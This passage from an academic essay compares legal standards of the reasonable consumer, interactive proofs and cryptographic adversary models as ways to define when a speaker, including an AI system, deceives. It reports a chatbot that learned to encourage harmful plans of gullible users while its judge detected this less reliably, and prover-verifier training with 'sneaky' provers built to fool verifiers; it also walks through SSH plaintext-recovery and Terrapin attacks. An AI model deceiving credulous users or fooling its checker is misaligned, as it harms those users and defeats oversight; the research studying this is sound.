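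German courts had often assumed a less capable listener than this one. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, an article giving a German view, describes the consumer in German judgments as helpless, immature and easily misled by advertising. It calls that portrait inaccurate and contrasts it with the sensible, attentive buyer in the European cases.

A later case, *Estée Lauder* (2000), is comparable to Rejuvenescence Cream because it concerned a firming cream with "lifting" in its name. The Court of Justice again left the decision to the national court, but indicated that, at first sight, an average consumer ought not to expect lasting effects from such a cream. The word "ought" describes what a consumer should understand, which may differ from what real buyers understand.

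*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopts the same benchmark. Its recitals state that the average consumer test is "not a statistical test" and that courts must use their own judgement to determine the consumer's typical reaction. The average consumer in law can therefore be more careful than most real shoppers. For example, a court may find that the average consumer reads the back of a packet even if most shoppers never do.

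### Compass Banca and the limits of rationality

In 2024 the Court of Justice had to consider how rational the average consumer is. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) describe the facts in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. The Italian bank Compass Banca gave personal loan customers an insurance contract to sign at the same time as the loan, although the insurance covered unrelated risks. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as a single offer. The authority wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures, and fined it €4.7 million when it refused.

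The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked whether the average consumer should still be defined as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, or as someone with limited rationality. The Court of Justice avoided both terms. It held that a reasonably observant consumer may have cognitive biases, and that being reasonably well-informed doesn't mean knowing the details of a particular transaction. But a risk of bias makes a practice unfair only if it is "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour.

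A blog commentary on the judgment, *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), reports that the court did not consider presenting the loan and insurance contracts together aggressive in itself, but that the practice could still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they couldn't have the loan without the insurance. On that question, the court pointed to the applicant's need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the combined presentation and the short time for deciding. None of these is a defect in the customer's reasoning. A person who reads carefully when choosing a phone may sign quickly when she needs a loan, so what counts as reasonable attention depends on her situation.

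The judgment also has a lower limit, which Luzak (2025) approves of in *European “consumer” notion*. A practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". The average consumer therefore lies between Sobel's credulous listener and the correctly informed Bayesian, and Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to disagree about where.

### Groups that a speaker can foresee

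Both legal systems use a different listener when a seller addresses a particular group. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC judges an advertisement offering a cure to the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. In a case about a weight-loss product, it considered how attractive the promise of losing weight without dieting is to people who dread dieting. In later guidance on children's advertising, the FTC explains that an interpretation may be reasonable for a child even if it would be unreasonable for an adult. The adjustment can also favour the seller, since the FTC would judge a prescription drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know.

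The European rule goes beyond groups that a seller chooses to address. Under the Directive's chapter on *Unfair Commercial Practices*, a court takes the perspective of a vulnerable group's average member if

- the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of that group,
- the group is clearly identifiable,
- its members are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and
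- the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect.

Credulity appears in this list even though a practice that misleads only a very credulous consumer is normally lawful. The exception applies when the credulous people form an identifiable group. A seller can't easily adapt his message to a few credulous people scattered through a general audience. But if he writes to people on a list of past fraud victims, he can foresee the effect, and their gullibility no longer excuses him.

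This rule would be difficult to apply to the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged the harmful plans of the 2% of users who were gullible. The chatbot distinguished those users from the rest, so in one sense they were identifiable. But no developer had decided to target them, and standard tests didn't reveal the behaviour. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen it, which is easier to argue now that researchers have published the result.

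### Surveys, percentages and the judge's own reading

A court usually begins by reading the advertisement itself. The FTC takes an express claim to mean what it states, and can often infer an implied claim from the advertisement as a whole. An advertisement can be deceptive in context even if every sentence in it is true. Accurate small print may also fail to correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline.

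When the meaning is less clear, the FTC looks for outside evidence, such as surveys, consumer tests of the advertisement, testimony and expert opinion. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaskan natives had made them by hand, and the goods alone were not enough to establish this.

Neither the 1983 statement nor the 1998 egg judgment sets a percentage of people who must be misled. The Court of Justice left that to national law, and German courts had often treated 10 to 15% as enough. American courts have accepted similar figures. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's findings against a Firestone tyre advertisement after a survey found that about 15% of respondents took a false message about safety from it. The court added that the findings would have been hard to overturn even at 10%. In 2002 another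 appeals court accepted 15% in a dispute between makers of antacids.

These figures are not a general threshold, because the courts were deciding whether the evidence before them was sufficient, and the percentage depends on how the survey was done. Suppose 22% of people who see an advertisement say that the product cures colds, but 12% of a control group say so after seeing a version without the disputed claim. The claim then accounts for only about 10 percentage points. The rest may come from guessing, leading questions or what people already believed.

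A survey also can't establish by itself which answers are reasonable. If 15% of respondents misunderstand a sentence, that suggests the mistake is natural, but a judge must still decide whether those people read it with reasonable care. In practice courts often infer reasonableness partly from frequency, as the FTC did when it dismissed the Danish pastry error as confined to "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience. This makes the standard easier to apply, but it gives little protection to people who had good reasons for an unusual reading.

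Surveys remain useful because judges may be poor substitutes for the audience. A judge knows the sentence is disputed and reads it more slowly than a shopper would. In a 2019 English case about broadband advertising, the High Court allowed the advertising regulator to use empirical research to determine what the average consumer knows (ICLR, 2019). Evidence about real consumers can therefore help define the legal listener, although the court decides how much weight to give it.

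### Rules for AI systems

Recent laws on artificial intelligence also refer to a reasonable listener. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI system. Providers are exempt if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, given the circumstances and the context of use. A recital adds that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them.

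California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which provide human-like conversation to meet a user's social needs. The operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person using it would be misled into believing it was human. The two rules treat doubtful cases differently, though they sound alike.

| How the chatbot appears to a reasonable adult user | Notice under Article 50(1) | Notice under SB 243 |
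|---|---|---|
| Obviously a machine | Not required | Not required |
| Could be either | Required | Not required |
| Apparently human | Required | Required |

The European provider must disclose that users are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, so it must also disclose in doubtful cases. California's SB 243 requires notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, so they may get no notice when this is uncertain. The law removes this condition for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

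Both rules concern only whether the user is talking to a machine, so a chatbot that says it is a machine and then lies about a roof satisfies both.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is broader. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour or aim to, appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. A developer may therefore break the rule without intending to deceive.

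Article 5(1)(a) refers to "a person or a group of persons" and does not mention a reasonable person. It limits liability mainly by requiring significant harm, so if a seller's chatbot causes a small loss by lying, consumer law would usually apply instead. On their enacted timetables, the Article 5(1)(a) ban took effect in February 2025, SB 243 in January 2026 and Article 50(1) in August 2026, so all three apply in December 2026.

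### Who bears the cost of a misunderstanding

If a court finds a reading unreasonable, the person who misunderstood bears the loss, but if it finds the reading reasonable, the seller has to change the message or pay. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit acknowledged this in 1944, when it left the FTC to weigh the chance of deception against "the inconvenience, or worse, to the merchant" of changing a name or a package. *Who is the average consumer?* makes a similar point about European law. When judges are asked to use their own judgement, they have to decide how much protection consumers should have, which no study of consumer behaviour can determine.

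A serious objection to treating "reasonable" as a description of how people think is that the case for protecting people from a misunderstanding depends on what it costs them and what it would cost to prevent. Suppose that 3% of a million readers misunderstand a loan advertisement and lose €50 each, a total of €1.5 million. The lender could prevent this by adding a sentence that costs €20,000. Those readers may be careless, but excusing the lender for that reason would let it save €20,000 at their expense. Now suppose that 0.1% of a million customers buy a Danish pastry because they think it comes from Denmark, and each considers the mistake worth €1. The loss is €1,000, so spending €20,000 on new labels would make little sense. The two groups could be equally inattentive, so how well they reason doesn't explain why the case for protecting the first is stronger.

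A rule that reduces total costs can still be unfair to the people who misunderstand a loan contract, since they may be the ones who can least afford the loss. The rules on vulnerable groups partly correct for this, but only for people whom a trader could identify or foresee.

The best defence of the reasonable-listener standard is that any usable standard has to divide responsibility for misunderstandings between speakers and listeners. A rule that protected every listener would make speakers liable for all misunderstandings, and many would respond by saying less, depriving listeners of information that most of them could have used. If the law protected only perfect reasoners, ordinary people would bear nearly all the harm from misunderstandings. The reasonable-listener standard falls between the two, and courts can adjust it for children, patients or borrowers in a hurry.

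That defence explains why the law has to draw a line, but it doesn't show that a court has drawn it in the right place. It also leaves the speaker uncertain. Carl's reading is easy to exclude, but there are many readings between his and the obvious one that a court might or might not accept. Even with surveys to reduce the uncertainty, a speaker who wants to know in advance whether a message passes has to predict how a judge will read it.

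## Prescribing how the listener checks a message

A speaker wouldn't have to predict how a judge will read a message if the listener followed a published procedure for deciding what to believe. Computer scientists have studied such procedures, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. An interactive proof completely specifies the listener's procedure, so the promise can cover every speaker, including a liar with unlimited computing power.

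### Completeness and soundness

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, describe a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover wants the verifier to accept a claim, and there is no limit on what he can compute. The verifier can do only efficient computations, but she can toss coins and keep the results to herself. Her procedure V tells her what to ask, how to check the answers and when to accept. V and an honest prover P form an interactive proof if they satisfy two conditions:

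- Completeness: for every true claim s, V accepts s with probability close to 1 in a conversation with P.
- Soundness: for every false claim s and every prover P*, V accepts s with probability close to 0 in a conversation with P*.

A verifier who accepts everything satisfies the first condition, and one who rejects everything satisfies the second, so neither means much without the other.

The soundness condition fixes V before P*, so a liar may study the whole procedure before deciding what to say. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how he works, as long as she trusts her own coin tosses. Unlike the correctly informed Bayesian listener, she also doesn't need to know how often speakers lie.

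### Two graphs and a secret coin

A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because it means ruling out every relabelling, and a graph with 20 dots has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

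Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give an interactive proof that two graphs G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. She relabels the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs H came from.
4. The verifier compares his answer with her coin. If he is wrong, she rejects the claim.

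If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to only one of the two graphs, and a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which. If the claim is false, a random relabelling of G₀ looks exactly like a random relabelling of G₁. H is then statistically independent of the coin, just as a one-time pad's ciphertext is independent of the message, so the prover can only guess. He survives one round with probability 1/2, ten rounds with probability 1/1024, and twenty with probability below one in a million. (A blind tasting tests someone who claims to tell two colas apart in the same way.)

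The probability that an accepted claim is false can be much higher than 1/1024, because it also depends on how many of the claims people bring to the verifier are false. If only one in 1,000 is true, then after ten rounds she accepts the true claim and, on average, about one of the 999 false ones, so about half the claims she accepts are false. Twenty rounds reduce that share to about 0.1%.

The coin tosses have to be unpredictable, because a prover who knew them in advance could give the right answers without being able to tell the graphs apart. Goldreich and colleagues note that a verifier who tosses no coins can check only claims in the class NP, for which the prover could send a short written proof instead.

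### Which verifiers each guarantee covers

Soundness can't hold for every verifier, because one possible verifier accepts every claim. Another follows the protocol and then reverses its verdict, as Carl would. Nothing about the prover could stop either from accepting a false claim.

Yet an interactive proof can also be zero-knowledge, a property that does cover every verifier. The verifier then learns nothing from the proof beyond the truth of the claim. Formally, for every efficient verifier V*, honest or not, an efficient simulator must exist whose output on every true claim is indistinguishable from V*'s view of its interaction with the honest prover.

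The graph protocol above probably fails this test. A dishonest verifier who has a third graph and wants to know which of the two it matches can send it in place of H and learn the answer from the prover's reply. Goldreich and colleagues repair the protocol by making the verifier first show that she already knows where H came from, without revealing it. She then learns nothing new from the prover's answer. They say of a related proof that they have to overcome "a universal quantifier that is not well understood", since nobody can list all the ways a verifier might cheat.

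That related proof shows that two graphs are isomorphic without revealing the relabelling. The prover sends a random relabelling H, the verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the original graphs, and the prover shows how that graph becomes H. The simulator first guesses the result of the toss, makes H from the graph it guessed, and discards the round if the guess was wrong. This takes two attempts per round on average and produces records that look exactly like real ones.

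The same trick produces a convincing record even when the graphs are not isomorphic, so a recorded conversation is not evidence for anyone who reads it later. Only the verifier who tossed the coins gets the guarantee, so a seller couldn't convince readers by printing such a proof in an advertisement.

| Guarantee | Who must follow the procedure | Who may do anything | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
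| Semantic security | Sender and recipient | Any efficient eavesdropper | What the eavesdropper learns about the message |
| Zero-knowledge | Prover | Any efficient verifier | What the verifier learns beyond the truth of the claim |
| Soundness | Verifier | Any prover | How often the verifier accepts a false claim |

Zero-knowledge is closer to semantic security than soundness is. Zero-knowledge and semantic security both limit what a receiver can learn, which the sender controls. Soundness limits false belief, which also depends on how the receiver checks a message, so its definition has to fix the receiver's procedure. "This speaker deceives no possible listener" would limit false belief for every receiver, without fixing that procedure. A verifier who accepts everything rules out such a guarantee, because it accepts false claims too.

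### Models that prove their own answers

Several groups have tried to train provers of this kind. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) keep a hand-written, provably sound verifier and train a model both to answer a question and to convince that verifier. Soundness holds for every question and every model, but the model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average over questions drawn from some distribution, since no training method can ensure that a model always succeeds.

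Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier can check this equation and check that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so none can be larger than 6. No proof of a wrong answer exists, so the soundness error is zero.

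Amit and colleagues trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

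Someone who uses the last model and accepts only proven answers will discard about 2.6% of correct answers and never accept a wrong one. The model trained on answers alone is right slightly more often, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong.

The main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now widely used to train language models, implements their reinforcement method. But training a model with a verifier protects its later users only if they also run a verifier on its answers.

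### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier by hand. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game in which the verifier, like the prover, is a trained model. The game rewards an honest prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The aim is a verifier that no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool.

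This is soundness over a smaller set of provers. It may be enough for a developer who takes answers only from models in that family, but a more capable model could find arguments unlike any the verifier was trained on. Even within the family, nothing formally guarantees that training will reach the intended equilibrium. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, which learned to do harm that its judge detected less reliably, shows why a verifier needs to be trained against provers that try to fool it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report that training in such games has also made solutions easier for human raters to check under time pressure.

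Models trained this way give fewer correct answers than models trained only to be correct, a drop that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. The first learns only to solve problems. The second, the translator, then learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a weaker system can check them, while keeping the answers the same. The equilibria of the paper's game correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable. The verifier still has to catch wrong answers, because a faithful translation preserves them.

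### Claims that nobody can check this way

Interactive proofs cover a wide range of claims. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A related kind of protocol, called an argument, is sound only against provers limited to efficient computation.

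No computation can settle whether "the roof leaks" is true without evidence about the roof, so it is not a problem of this kind. One reply is to replace it with a claim about fixed records. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists the J requirements the schedule must meet, draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says.

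This reply has two weaknesses. The check can't detect an error in the records, so a seller who provides a false surveyor's report can prove that his claims agree with it. Random checks may also save no work. If one requirement out of 100 fails, the organizer needs 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is more work than checking all 100. The graph protocol needs few rounds because a false claim has a 50% chance of failing in each round.

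There is no reply for claims without a definite truth value, such as "this is a charming house". Zhang and colleagues exclude such claims from their model.

### People who check carelessly

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

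1 − c(1 − q),

because in the worst case every mistake lets it through. Over several checks these bounds multiply. If a claim is true and the prover always answers adequately, she accepts it after n checks with probability at least cⁿ, because in the worst case any mistake makes her reject it.

In the graph protocol q is 1/2, which gives these bounds:

| c | False claim accepted, 5 rounds (at most) | True claim accepted, 5 rounds (at least) | False claim accepted, 10 rounds (at most) | True claim accepted, 10 rounds (at least) |
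|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 100% | 0.10% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 3.3% | 95% | 0.11% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 5.0% | 59% | 0.25% | 35% |

Occasional mistakes therefore help a liar only a little, but they can easily cost an honest speaker the verifier's acceptance.

Smaller checks can reduce mistakes. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table C. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the verifier can pick a random list x of 0s and 1s and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes much less arithmetic. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication, given the same total effort. They bound the chance of accepting a wrong result at 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five checks. But they assumed how demanding each task is rather than measuring it. If the full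 multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, its bound would fall to about 3.4%, nearly the same as for the five checks.

It is harder to ensure that c holds whatever the prover says, including answers designed to confuse the verifier. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations from language models made human fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. A prover can also steer the conversation away from the weak points of his claim. Zhang and colleagues propose that the verifier ignore the conversation with some fixed probability and draw a check at random from the full list, so that the guarantee depends only on those draws.

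So a mathematical reply exists, but the value of its central number, c, is unknown. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played both roles. The verifier rejected most deliberately wrong defences in two stress tests, but whether accepted answers were more accurate than the rest depended on the task and the pair of models. No people took part, so the simulations can't measure c for a human verifier.

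### True claims chosen to mislead

Soundness concerns only false claims. The doctor who told his patient "The test found no infection" could have proved it, and Mary could have proved that Valentino had been ill.

Zero-knowledge proofs can make such half-truths more convincing. Goldreich and colleagues show that, if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. If the laboratory digitally signed the patient's results, the doctor could prove that they show no infection without revealing anything else in them. This would protect the patient's privacy if the doctor were talking to her employer, but when he is talking to the patient, it hides the tumour from her.

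One reply is to let the listener choose the claims. In the scheduling example, the organizer writes the list of requirements before the conversation begins, so the model can't leave out an awkward one. The patient could likewise ask the doctor to prove that the signed results contain no abnormal finding, which he couldn't do. This works when a fixed record limits what the listener can ask about. It helps much less when the listener doesn't know which questions matter, which is often why she needed an expert.

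A speaker can also mislead by deliberately failing to prove something true. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their definition requires proofs of true claims but doesn't require anyone to convince the verifier that a false claim is false. If a patient takes a failed proof as a sign that the claim is false, a doctor who wants to sell her more tests could pretend he can't prove that her results are clear.

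She can protect herself by asking for a proof of either the claim or its negation, and keeping her earlier belief if she gets neither. Shamir's theorem makes this possible in principle for the problems it covers, because a computation that decides whether a claim is true also decides whether its negation is true. The doctor could then leave her uninformed but could rarely make her accept a falsehood about that claim. Whether leaving her uninformed counts as deception again depends on the baseline.

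## How restricting listeners differs from restricting adversaries

Apart from the comparison with a reference speaker, every useful promise so far covers only some listeners, such as those who reason correctly, those who resemble a model, or those a court considers reasonable. Cryptography restricts its adversaries too, and nobody considers semantic security defective for that reason. This partly defends restricting listeners, but the two kinds of restriction differ in ways that affect what a promise is worth.

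### How much a security proof assumes

Besides limiting the adversary's computing time, a security proof usually assumes, without proof, that some problem is hard. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, explains that such a proof shows how to turn any adversary who breaks a scheme into one who breaks a simpler component. His example is CBC-MAC, a method of attaching a tag to a message so that the recipient can detect tampering. If an adversary sees tags for a billion messages of one kilobyte each, the chance of a forgery is at most 2⁻⁵⁵ more than the insecurity of AES, the cipher inside it. This bound is precise and useful, but it relies on the security of AES, which nobody has proved.

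A security definition also specifies what the adversary may do and what counts as success. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare defined security for protocols that give two parties a shared key. Their adversary may demand that one party reveal its key, but then knowing the other party's copy doesn't count as success, because no protocol could prevent it. One could defend leaving out Carl in the same way, since no informative speaker can stop a listener from believing the opposite of what he hears.

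Finally, most proofs leave out side channels, such as timing or error messages that leak information. More broadly, *Mind the Gap* (Cohn-Gordon and Cremers, 2017) argues that significant gaps remain between the security that users of messaging apps might expect and what researchers have formally proved.

### An attack outside the model

SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, is a well-documented example of such a gap. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) showed that SSH's encryption was insecure, proposed several changes and proved the modified versions secure. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) explained how to attack one of those versions if programmers added that version in the obvious way to OpenSSH, the most common SSH software.

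SSH sends data in packets. The first four bytes of a packet give its length, and SSH encrypts them along with the rest. The receiver must decrypt the first block to learn how much data to wait for, and can't check for tampering until all of it has arrived. In the version under attack, the receiver decrypts each block using only the key and the ciphertext block before it. Suppose an attacker knows that some block of a message begins with the number 0 or 32, and wants to know which.

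1. He copies the ciphertext of that block and of the block before it, and sends the pair as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and treats its first four bytes as the length of the packet.
3. If the number is 0, which is too short to be valid, the server closes the connection. If it is 32, the server waits for more data.

The attacker can tell the two messages apart every time, although the proof ruled this out. The theorem is true of the model used in the proof, where the receiver gets a complete ciphertext and returns either the message or a single error symbol. The server behaves differently from this model, which has no length field and so gives the adversary no way to make a server wait.

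Albrecht and colleagues also attacked the standard version of OpenSSH. Each attempt had about a one in 260,000 chance of recovering 32 bits of a chosen block, and each ended the connection.

*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) then modeled these features of SSH and proved that, within the model, SSH is secure with a different mode of encryption. But researchers later found another omission. The two ends of an SSH connection count the messages they exchange. In the Terrapin attack, an attacker inserts a harmless message before encryption begins, which puts the client's count one ahead of the server's, and then deletes the server's first encrypted message, so the counts agree again and the client notices nothing. The slides *Terrapin Attack* (2024) report that earlier work had proved all the affected modes secure. The proofs hold again once both ends adopt a countermeasure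 that includes resetting the counts. About 11 million servers already offered this countermeasure.

These failures support the reply. Cryptographers do leave out some adversaries that turn out to be real, so a definition of "does not deceive" can't be defective merely because it leaves out some listeners.

### Stronger adversaries and better reasoners

Vadhan and Rosen point out that the sender and receiver work within some fixed polynomial time, while the scheme must resist adversaries who take much longer. A proof against these stronger adversaries also covers weaker ones, because a stronger adversary could always run the weaker one's program.

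In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) repaired the earlier models by letting the adversary set part of what each end remembers, which in SSH is the message count. They then asked which of eight SSH encryption modes still prevent him from tampering with the sequence of messages at each of three levels of access to the plaintext. The table shows four of the modes. In "Encrypt-and-MAC", the sender computes the tag from the plaintext and sends it beside the ciphertext.

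| Mode | Adversary sees only ciphertexts | Adversary also learns the plaintexts | Adversary chooses the plaintexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| CBC with encrypt-and-MAC | Secure | Secure | Insecure |
| CTR with encrypt-and-MAC | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |

As the adversary gets stronger, a mode can go from secure to insecure but never back.

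Listeners have no such order. A guarantee for good reasoners does not cover credulous listeners, such as the buyer who took an exaggerated house rating at face value. A guarantee for credulous listeners can also fail for sophisticated ones, who can read too much into a plain statement.

Suppose the front and back slopes of a roof are each sound with probability 0.8, independently. A seller who has looked only at the front says, "The front slope is sound." In fact both slopes are sound. A credulous buyer believes him and leaves her probability for the back at 0.8.

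An experienced buyer wonders why he mentioned only the front. She assumes that he knows the condition of both slopes. If both were sound, she thinks, he would usually say so, and would mention only the front 10% of the time. If only the front were sound, he would always mention just the front. Her probability that the back slope is sound therefore falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

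If the baseline is the buyer's prior, the seller has deceived the suspicious buyer but not the credulous one, although his statement was true and he hid nothing. Her suspicion serves her well against a seller who behaves as she assumes.

| What the seller does | True condition of the back slope | Credulous buyer's probability for the truth | Experienced buyer's probability for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
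| Reports the only slope he looked at | Sound | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Knows both slopes and avoids mentioning the leak | Leaks | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The experienced buyer can misjudge the first seller and still be the better reasoner, because she uses Bayes' rule correctly and her assumption may fit most sellers she has met. The credulous buyer does better with this seller only because she doesn't think to ask why he left out the back.

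We can instead order listeners, to some extent, by how closely they understand the speaker. The earlier bound of exp(2δ) on a listener's error applies to everyone who misjudges the speaker by δ or less. However, this ranking changes with the speaker, whereas a limit of 2¹⁰⁰ steps on an adversary means the same thing for every encryption scheme.

Restricting listeners differs in kind from restricting adversaries because security depends on whether any adversary could succeed, while non-deception depends on what a listener will in fact believe. Extra ability can only make an adversary more dangerous, but it may change a listener's beliefs for better or worse. We can also combine two adversaries into one with the powers of both, so that a proof against the combined adversary covers each of them. No single listener could stand in for both the credulous buyer and the experienced one, since she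 would have to give the back slope two different probabilities at once.

### What could refute the assumption

Cryptographers can test the assumption that AES is hard to break by trying to break it. They have tried in public for more than two decades, and anyone who succeeded could prove it to everyone else. Their failure doesn't prove that AES is secure, but it is good evidence, since a successful attack would make its discoverer famous.

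A listener class is harder to test than an adversary class. "This speaker deceives no credulous listener" describes a hypothetical person, so no fact about real people can refute it. Evidence can test the further claim that the system's users are credulous. One user who takes "The front slope is sound" as a hint about the back slope refutes the claim that all users are credulous. Testing a claim about most users requires a sample. If 200 randomly chosen users all respond as credulous listeners would, a developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of users would respond differently.

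That result applies only to the messages in the test. A system that talks to millions of people will soon say things that no test included, and a system trained to please its users may find the sentences they misunderstand. People also change, so the result can become outdated. Credulous buyers, for example, may become suspicious after reading a few news stories about dishonest sellers.

Still, this is a difference of degree. Whether AES is hard to break is a mathematical question, but cryptographers also have to check empirically whether a model leaves out something a real attacker can see. The SSH models did, and researchers found the omissions by examining real software. Studying real people could similarly reveal errors in a model of listeners. Developers could also invite public attacks, as cryptographers do, by publishing the belief rule they assume and rewarding anyone who finds a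 message that real users understand differently. This would not produce decades of evidence at once, but a model tested this way would be better than one that nobody outside the company has tried to refute.

### Whether the restriction decides what words mean

A limit on an adversary's running time does not depend on what any string means. Suppose a sender replaces each ciphertext with another string by some fixed, efficient rule. The scheme is as secure as before, even if the new strings resemble words, because anyone who could break the new ciphertexts could break the old ones by applying the rule first.

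Suppose an honest seller swaps "leaks" and "is sound" in everything he says about a roof. To a credulous buyer, he becomes a liar, though his messages carry exactly the same information. Her rule for forming beliefs determines which condition of the roof each sentence indicates, so a definition that covers only her already fixes what the seller's words mean and whether his silence about the back slope counts as a hint. Restricting the definition to such a buyer therefore settles much of what people argue about when they accuse someone of deception, before anyone examines the speaker.

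The correctly informed Bayesian listener is an exception. She works out what a sentence means from how often this seller says it in each state, so the exchange doesn't affect her once she knows about it. But she can do this only because the definition gives her the seller's true rule, and every speaker passes the test for her on average. Restricting listeners to any other class with a fixed belief rule differs in kind from putting a time limit on adversaries.

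### Assuming the part that nobody can define

Researchers who apply cryptographic definitions to AI face the same difficulty. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) want definitions that support proofs about language models and the agents built on them. They argue that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such general systems. For example, a system that answers "What is my next meeting?" with "The one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. They think that deciding what is harmful depends on deeply philosophical questions of truth and ethics.

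They assume that the answer exists. A predicate φ takes a prompt, its context and the system's result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. They state that φ is "not implementable", so no program computes it, but their definitions can still refer to it.

A system is p-complete if, for every efficient way of choosing a prompt and context from the available data, its result satisfies φ with probability at least p. For security, they let an adversary tamper with the system. Depending on the version, he may see the trained model, add to its training data or insert text into the context. He wins if the result violates φ, and his advantage is

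Pr[he wins] − (1 − p).

If a system is 0.99-complete, it may fail 1% of the time without an adversary. An adversary who makes it fail 5% of the time therefore has an advantage of 0.04. The system is secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above some small ε. A second predicate excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

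This approach lets us prove things about systems built from parts. Suppose φ requires a result to be both helpful and harmless. One system, which Villa and colleagues call "creative", proposes a helpful answer, and a second, "boring" system accepts or rejects it after checking whether it is harmless. They prove that if each system is complete and secure for its own task, the combination is complete and secure for φ. Similarly, a proof about AES-based encryption can assume that AES is secure without proving it.

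Anyone who includes non-deception in φ has to assume a belief rule for the listener, because φ receives only the prompt, the context and the result. The definition would then cover every efficient adversary who tampers with the system, but only the listeners who follow the assumed rule. Even the empty result that the combined system returns after a rejection could mislead someone who treats silence as an answer.

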